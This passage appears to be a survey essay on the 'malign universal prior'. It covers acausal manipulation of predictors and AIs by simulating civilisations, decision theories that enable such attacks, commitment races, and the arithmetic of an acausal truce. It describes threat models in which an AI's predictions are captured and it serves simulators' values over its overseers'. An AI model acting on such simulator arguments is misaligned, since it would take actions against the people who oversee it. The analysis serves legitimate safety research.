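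The commenters on nostalgebraist's objection disagreed about whether anyone could send a message through a reflective oracle. One argued that if a civilisation uses the oracle to see its own future and then does the opposite, it will get only random noise. If it goes along with what it sees, it may have many consistent futures, and nothing determines which one the oracle will show. Another replied that if there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions and only two consistent futures, the oracle has still conveyed 99 bits. Reflective oracles therefore make it possible to state the manipulation problem consistently, but they don't show whether manipulation succeeds.

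Meulemans and colleagues go further by having each agent predict its own actions and its observations with a single model. The agent treats its choice as evidence about which universe it is in, and therefore about what similar agents will do. This is evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. The agent doesn't have to work out what would follow if a fixed function gave a different output, which functional decision theory requires but has no precise method for yet.

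In their main example, two identical agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but don't know that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round. Mutual cooperation earns each of them 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Each gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn in this way always defects against a defector. The two agents eventually cooperate for ever if

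α > m/(1 + m),

and otherwise they always defect. If m is 0.25, for example, α has to exceed 20 percent. They may defect for many rounds first, but because they always make the same move, each becomes more confident that the other is a copy.

Agents in separate worlds have no earlier rounds to learn from. In the first round, cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting if the other agent is a copy and 1 less if it isn't, so cooperating is better only if α, the prior probability that the other agent is a copy, exceeds 50 percent. Evidence from past rounds lowered that threshold to 20 percent. A manipulator that simulates its target can gather such evidence, but the target can't.

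The general theorems show that if the agents' priors contain a grain of truth and rule out no possible history, repeated play eventually brings the agents close to an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does the best it can by its own beliefs, and those beliefs match what actually happens. If the agents also share a single prior, their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which they agree about what would follow if someone acted differently. Mutual defection can be an equilibrium of either kind, so the theorems don't guarantee cooperation.

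When agents can't see everything the others do, or don't know the rewards in advance, the result is weaker still. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then an equilibrium under suitable beliefs. Agents may believe that changing their behaviour would be catastrophic and never find out they are wrong. Universal manipulation could persist if every civilisation believed restraint would ruin it.

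Another of their theorems gives some support to the symmetry argument. On any universal machine, the universal prior links an agent's policy with its environment, which may contain other agents. A program that uses the same component in two agents can be shorter than one that describes them separately, so universes with similar agents tend to get more weight. The theorem shows that some agents and environments are arbitrarily similar, but it doesn't show that a typical manipulator resembles a typical target.

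All these results concern agents who share one universe and one oracle. One of the constructions also gives them all the same prior. The theorems don't cover worlds that never interact, or cases where one civilisation can simulate another but not the reverse. The agents also update on what they observe, so a civilisation that discovers it is safe stops choosing as if it might have been a target.

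### Committing before thinking

An agent with limited computing power also has to choose what to think about first. Suppose it works out that another agent has committed to an aggressive demand. Its best response may be to give in, so it might have done better to commit before considering the other agent. If everyone reasons like this, everyone hurries to commit, and some commitments will clash. Alignment researchers call this a commitment race.

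Agents in separate worlds share no clock, but they can still compete to commit after thinking as little as possible about each other. In the earlier game between a user and a manipulator, the manipulator might resolve to write false data even if users stop relying on the prior, hoping that they will decide resistance is pointless. Users might resolve never to rely on the prior, hoping that manipulators will give up. If both carry out their resolutions, the user gets 0 and the manipulator loses 1, whereas under a truce the user would have got 1 and the manipulator 0. A target with little computing power may have an advantage, because it can't be influenced by a threat it can't work out.

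In principle, an updateless agent avoids the race by choosing its whole policy at the start. But a limited agent knows little at the start, and its first prior may leave out important possibilities or include absurd ones. Abram Demski illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor returns every day to ask for another 100 dollars because of the same coin toss. The agent keeps paying because each payment is worthwhile according to its original prior, and after fifty years it has paid 1,825,000 dollars. Some readers were happy to pay, and Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition behind it.

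His second example is a hypothetical world of lizards who reward agents in other worlds for abandoning updateless policies. An agent that updates can dismiss the lizards once it has evidence that it lives somewhere else, but an updateless agent can't, because its policy still affects what happens in the lizards' world. A broad prior contains many such hypotheses, including ones about manipulators in simple worlds.

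Demski therefore defends what he calls open-minded updatelessness. In the original version, an agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or finds better principles for choosing priors, and then picks the policy that looks best under the revised prior. He considers a case in which people can't tell which of two priors expresses their beliefs, but an AI could later find out which one does. The AI should then use the better prior, even though an updateless agent that started out undecided might keep compromising between the two.

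On this approach, a civilisation that thinks of manipulation only late in its history could still join a truce by asking what it would have chosen had it thought of manipulation earlier. But it is hard to separate discoveries that improve the prior from those that reveal the civilisation's own position. For example, a civilisation that works out how short its laws of physics are might treat this as a mathematical discovery and include it in its prior. Its prior would then also include the knowledge that it is safe, and it would lose its updateless reason to refrain from manipulation.

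One of Demski's commenters asked whether an updateless agent with a computable approximation of the universal prior would want to exclude some hypotheses permanently. The commenter's example was universes that try to simulate the agent by searching for simple worlds whose inhabitants use the prior. The commenter thought one could argue either way. Excluding these hypotheses would protect the agent from manipulators but also stop it from considering a truce with them.

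Another commenter doubted that an early promise and a later act are linked to the same agents' choices. Humans' decision whether to program an AI to do something is probably linked mainly to the choices of other humans and other evolved species, while a superintelligence's decision a thousand years later is probably linked mainly to those of other superintelligences. This is a serious problem for a truce that young civilisations adopt, because their promises are evidence about what other young civilisations promise, but their powerful successors will decide whether to manipulate.

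### Whether it matters in practice

Christiano and Wyeth both doubt that manipulation through the universal prior will matter much in practice, partly because computation is limited. One reply to nostalgebraist generalises Christiano's point about reasoners far weaker than the agents in their own prior. Manipulators can take over a predictor only if they predict more efficiently than its other hypotheses do. They could not take over a predictor that already made the best possible use of its computing power. Real predictors are less efficient than that, so the risk depends on how much computing power they waste.

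Wyeth has doubts because the manipulators' world has to meet many conditions. If the target favours fast programs, the world must also meet them within a running time the target will tolerate.

Another commenter thought the problem was irrelevant to real AI, because developers aren't building systems around a naive self-locating module, and an AI trained from a language model could probably set manipulators' hypotheses aside, as people can. Computing limits do less to protect a system like Matolcsi's oracle, which never runs another world and only reasons about who might be simulating it, as people already do without special computing power.

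## Different decision procedures and different priors

Civilisations with enough computing power to foresee each other's choices may still choose differently, because they follow different decision theories or start from different priors. Inhabitants of identical worlds share both, but other civilisations may share neither. How much civilisations need to have in common for the defence to work depends partly on which of them could attack.

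### Which decision theories lead to an attack

According to Arbital's article on distant superintelligences, an attack should work by default under three conditions. The target AI must reason about what causes its sensory data. Its preferences must refer to those causes, such as the programmers whose keystrokes it detects, so that a false belief about them changes what it does. It must also expect distant superintelligences to care about its part of the universe and to use a logical decision theory. Agents using such a theory, a family that includes functional decision theory, choose as if their choice also determined the output of any accurate model of them.

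The last condition matters because simulations have no causal effects in another world. A causal reasoner sees only the resources they use, while a logical reasoner thinks that by running them it determines what the target will conclude about it. A comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* makes a similar point about Adversaria, the manipulators' world. It reduces two of Wyeth's conditions, the motive to influence other worlds and the ability to coordinate, to the single condition that some of Adversaria's inhabitants follow something like updateless decision theory and have a better prior than the target.

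If only logical reasoners attack, every attacker has a decision theory that would also allow it to join a truce. But an attack relies on a link between the manipulator's choice and the target's model of it, while a truce relies on a link between the manipulator's choice and those of other manipulators. A powerful target could accurately model one peculiar civilisation even if no other civilisation makes decisions the same way. Similarly, a player who takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem relies on the predictor's model of her, and needn't think the next player will take only the closed box too.

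Some causal reasoners also have a reason to attack. They may believe that somebody is physically running the program that computes their world, perhaps as one hypothesis inside a target's predictor. Their writing would then causally affect the prediction. In the earlier game between a user and a manipulator, the manipulator lost 1 by writing false data and gained 100 if the user relied on the prior. A causal reasoner would write false data if it thought there was more than a 1 percent chance that such a user's predictor was running its world. It would see no point in a truce, because nothing it does can cause other manipulators to refrain.

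This belief would usually be false, since nobody can run every program in the universal prior. But a program's weight in the prior doesn't depend on why its inhabitants produce their output, so a civilisation that manipulates because of a mistake has just as much weight as one that does it for sound acausal reasons. The attackers therefore probably include some that can't take part in a truce.

Attackers can't easily save resources by bluffing, either. A commenter under Arbital's article argued that an AI with a good model of a distant superintelligence would detect a bluff, so the superintelligence would really run the simulations, which require very few resources. The AI's belief in them would then be true, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs wouldn't help.

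### Causal reasoners as targets

A causal reasoner with no causal motive to attack can still be a victim, because it will obey simulators if it expects them to reward it.

In the comments under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, one reader was confident that no argument about simulators could motivate them to stab their family. Kosoy asked the reader to suppose they were almost certain that simulators would send the whole family to heaven if the reader stabbed them and to hell otherwise. The stabbing would then be for the family's own good, like surgery. The reader found it hard to imagine being more than 95 percent sure of such an argument. But with stakes this high, a causal reasoner would need far less confidence to act. The reader's real protection is a general distrust of such arguments, which a causal reasoner could also have.

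The commenter who treated the malign prior as a problem of decision theory suspected that each theory has its own weaknesses, and found it plausible that causal and evidential reasoners are vulnerable. Both usually infer where they are from their observations before they choose, so manipulators who control that inference also control the choice.

According to Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an agent is safe to the extent that it can't model a dangerous mind or can't consider logical decision theories. By this standard, even a causal reasoner is unsafe if it understands that others use such theories. The article proposes building the first advanced AI so that it never thinks about aliens. But an AI would naturally come across the subject, for example when considering why humans have seen no aliens. Ignorance also protects only targets that would be influenced through their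 own reasoning about manipulators. A target that could compute the universal prior itself would include the manipulators' programs in its sum even if it had never thought about them.

### The correlated share

The game between two identical worlds assumed that both make the same choice. Now suppose that there are many potential manipulators. A fraction c of them, by prior weight, make the same choice as the civilisation that is deciding, and c is called the correlated share. A fraction m of the others manipulate whatever it does. As before, g is the gain from manipulating after costs, and L is the loss if everyone else manipulates. If the loss is proportional to the weight of those who manipulate, the payoffs are

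refraining: −L(1 − c)m

manipulating: g − L(c + (1 − c)m).

The terms with m cancel, so refraining is better whenever cL is greater than g, whatever the uncorrelated manipulators do. With the earlier values of g = 1 and L = 3, this means c must be more than one third. For example, if c is 0.4 and all the uncorrelated manipulators go ahead, refraining is worth −1.8 and manipulating is worth −2.

Correlation can also be partial. Suppose other civilisations are 90 percent likely to refrain if this one refrains, and 50 percent likely if it manipulates. The difference of 40 percentage points then replaces c. If they match its choice with probability r either way, the difference is 2r − 1, so r has to exceed two thirds. In the twins' game, where a twin gained by defecting only a thousandth of what it lost if the other defected, the same formula gives the 50.05 percent mentioned earlier.

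The share depends on prior weight because programs with more weight do more damage. If a civilisation faces 1,000 potential manipulators, 999 of which decide as it does, the remaining one may have a description 20 bits shorter than each of the others. It then weighs about a thousand times as much as all the others together. The correlated share is 99.9 percent by headcount but only about 0.1 percent by prior weight, so the civilisation has no reason to refrain.

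Causal reasoners with no causal motive to manipulate the prior are excluded from the calculation of c, since they threaten nobody. If they hold half the weight of all civilisations and like-minded functional reasoners hold 30 percent, c is 60 percent rather than 30. A truce is therefore easier to reach than it might seem from a survey of everyone's decision theories.

### How much abstention protects a target

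A correlated share above the threshold gives civilisations a reason to abstain but doesn't make their targets safe. The following figures are illustrative and assume that civilisations that abstain don't imitate the target's data at all, so the target rules out their programs when it conditions on its record.

| Manipulators' weight relative to the honest program | Their share of the weight if none abstain | Their share if 99% abstain | Their share if 99.9% abstain |
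|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| 100,000 to 1 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 2²⁰ to 1 | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

In the last row, if a truce covers 99.9 percent of the manipulators' weight, the remaining manipulators still outweigh the honest program by about a thousand to one. To bring the manipulators' share below 10 percent, all but about one part in nine million of their weight would have to abstain. If their initial lead were only ten to one, one part in 90 could continue manipulating.

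These figures also undermine the threshold of one third, which depends on the loss falling in proportion to the weight that abstains. If a civilisation loses 3 when its predictions are totally controlled, and the manipulators' lead is 2²⁰, abstention by 99.9 percent of them reduces that loss by only about 0.003, while the civilisation gives up 1 by abstaining. Functional reasoners who expected the last 0.1 percent to manipulate would therefore manipulate too. They would refrain only if c were above about 99.9998 percent, or about 86 percent if the lead were ten to one. Manipulating also becomes more tempting as others abstain, because with 99.9 percent of the weight gone, each remaining manipulator has about a thousand times as much influence over the prediction as before.

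Xu remarks that the manipulation argument needs only one suitable world. One sufficiently simple world whose inhabitants decide differently is therefore enough to defeat a truce. If there are several such worlds, their inhabitants don't need a bargain to push in the same direction. Matolcsi points out in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that all simulators would like people to hand power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators value and then serves those values.

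Civilisations could protect targets better if they always imitated the data. Their weight would then support the honest prediction, and if 99.9 percent did this in the last row, the rest would have only 0.1 percent of the weight. But running the simulations would use resources. With the earlier payoffs, each civilisation would lose 2 this way and avoid nearly all of the loss of 3, leaving it with about −2. If all of them manipulated, each would also end up with −2, gaining 1 and losing 3. So between equal worlds, functional reasoners would have little reason to prefer protecting targets to manipulating them, unless targets lost more than manipulators gained.

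The manipulators' lead is unknown and may be negative. A commenter on Arbital's article observed that AIXI weighs every predictor, including some quite simple ones that reject the simulation argument for one reason or another. The commenter thought it debatable whether AIXI would assign a probability of 50 percent or 99.999 percent to being in a simulation. A truce that covered 99 percent of the manipulators would reduce their share of the probability to about 1 percent if the figure were 50 percent, but would make almost no difference if it were 99.999 percent.

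### Universal priors that disagree

All of these shares also depend on the choice of universal machine. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes this dependence as a widely recognised challenge for the theory. Program lengths on different machines differ by at most a constant, but Sterkenburg explains that this helps little. For two fixed machines, the difference per observation shrinks towards zero as the data grow. However, for any fixed sequence, one can choose two machines that assign it probabilities whose ratio is as large as one likes.

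Only the ratio of the weights matters for manipulation. Suppose a manipulators' world takes 60 bits on one machine and 110 on another. The 50-bit difference averages only 0.00005 bits per observation over a million observations, but it gives the world 2⁵⁰ times as much weight on the first machine as on the second.

Each civilisation must calculate the correlated share using its own prior, because that is the prior through which others could manipulate it. Two functional reasoners could have the same g and L and both expect to make the same decision as a certain group of manipulators. If that group has 80 percent of the weight on the first reasoner's machine and 20 percent on the second's, the first will refrain and the second will manipulate. Once they foresee this, neither can treat the other's choice as tied to its own.

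More data won't necessarily remove the disagreement. Shared data can bring different universal priors together, but civilisations in different worlds don't share data. Neth argues that computable approximations to the priors don't always converge even on shared data. Sterkenburg adds that for any two exact universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Anyone who uses an approximation must also decide when to stop improving it, so two civilisations with the same machine could end up with different priors by stopping at different points.

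The choice of universal machine matters even more to an agent that acts as well as predicts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI. For any computable policy, they build a universal prior under which departing from the policy very probably means zero reward for ever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as its expected rewards stay far enough above zero, and because it never tries departing, it never finds out that this belief is false. Likewise, two civilisations with the same decision theory could have universal priors that commit one to manipulation and the other to restraint.

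The freedom to choose a prior could also help a target. Leike and Hutter prove that mixing a universal prior with any single computable hypothesis gives another universal prior. A target could therefore reserve half of its prior for a description of its own world and its place in it. If the description were exactly right, it would have at least as much weight as all other hypotheses combined, and its share would grow as observations ruled out other hypotheses. But a target that already knew so much would hardly need the prior, and someone could use the same theorem to reserve half for a manipulators' world instead.

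Sterkenburg argues that universal priors are reliable because they give some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, and that it isn't clear what a preference for simplicity adds. On this view, a target could greatly reduce the weight of simple foreign worlds without giving up its long-run guarantees. As with the filter discussed earlier, it is hard to know which programs to penalise.

Different machines also make it less likely that two civilisations can threaten each other equally. Manipulators look for targets whose machines can describe the manipulators' world in few bits, but those targets may have almost no power to manipulate them in return. Suppose the laws of civilisation A's world take 20 bits to describe on civilisation B's machine, while the laws of B's world take 60 bits on A's. A can then manipulate B much more easily than B can manipulate A, even if they have equal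 computing power. If every civilisation built its machine around its own physics, foreign laws would take many bits to describe, and every civilisation would be safer from manipulation, except by worlds with the same laws.

### How common correlated decisions are

Oesterheld argues that cooperation based on correlated decisions doesn't require reciprocity. An agent should help others who reason alike even if they can't help it in return, because its choice is also correlated with the choices of agents who can. For example, suppose three civilisations form a ring in which each can manipulate only the next. None can retaliate against the one that can manipulate it, but if they all decide alike, each gives up a gain of 1 by refraining and avoids a loss of 3. If they form a line instead, no one can manipulate the first, so it gains nothing when the others refrain.

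Oesterheld also holds that helping others benefits an agent in this way only if those others are superrational cooperators too. Civilisations in a truce might therefore spare one another but keep manipulating causal reasoners, if they could tell the two kinds of agent apart. They could probably do this while simulating a target.

Oesterheld argues that correlation is widespread because we probably live in a universe or multiverse so vast that some of its inhabitants surely think about these problems as we do. Their goals may differ from ours, since he regards what agents want as largely separate from how well they reason. In his example, one agent wants only to reduce suffering but lives in a world where little suffering remains. Another wants art and interesting events but lives in a world that already has plenty of both, along with a lot of suffering. Each could do far more for the other's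 values than for its own, and if they reason alike about this, each will act on the other's values.

Manipulators with an acausal motive all care about other worlds and take logical decision theories seriously, so they may think more alike than civilisations in general. Meulemans and colleagues also found that the universal prior favours worlds whose agents have parts in common, which is another reason to expect correlation among manipulators.

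However, Oesterheld's scheme can work with much less correlation than a truce needs. In his twenty-player game, where each player either gives every other player 2 dollars or keeps 5, giving is worthwhile if at least three of the other nineteen players decide in the same way. The remaining players do no harm, whereas in a truce the uncorrelated civilisations keep manipulating, and with a large enough lead they can control the predictions by themselves.

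Hofstadter's test gives little reason to expect near-unanimity, since most of his friends defected. They had all read the same description of the problem and knew that the other players were his friends too. Civilisations with different physics and different priors would have much less in common.
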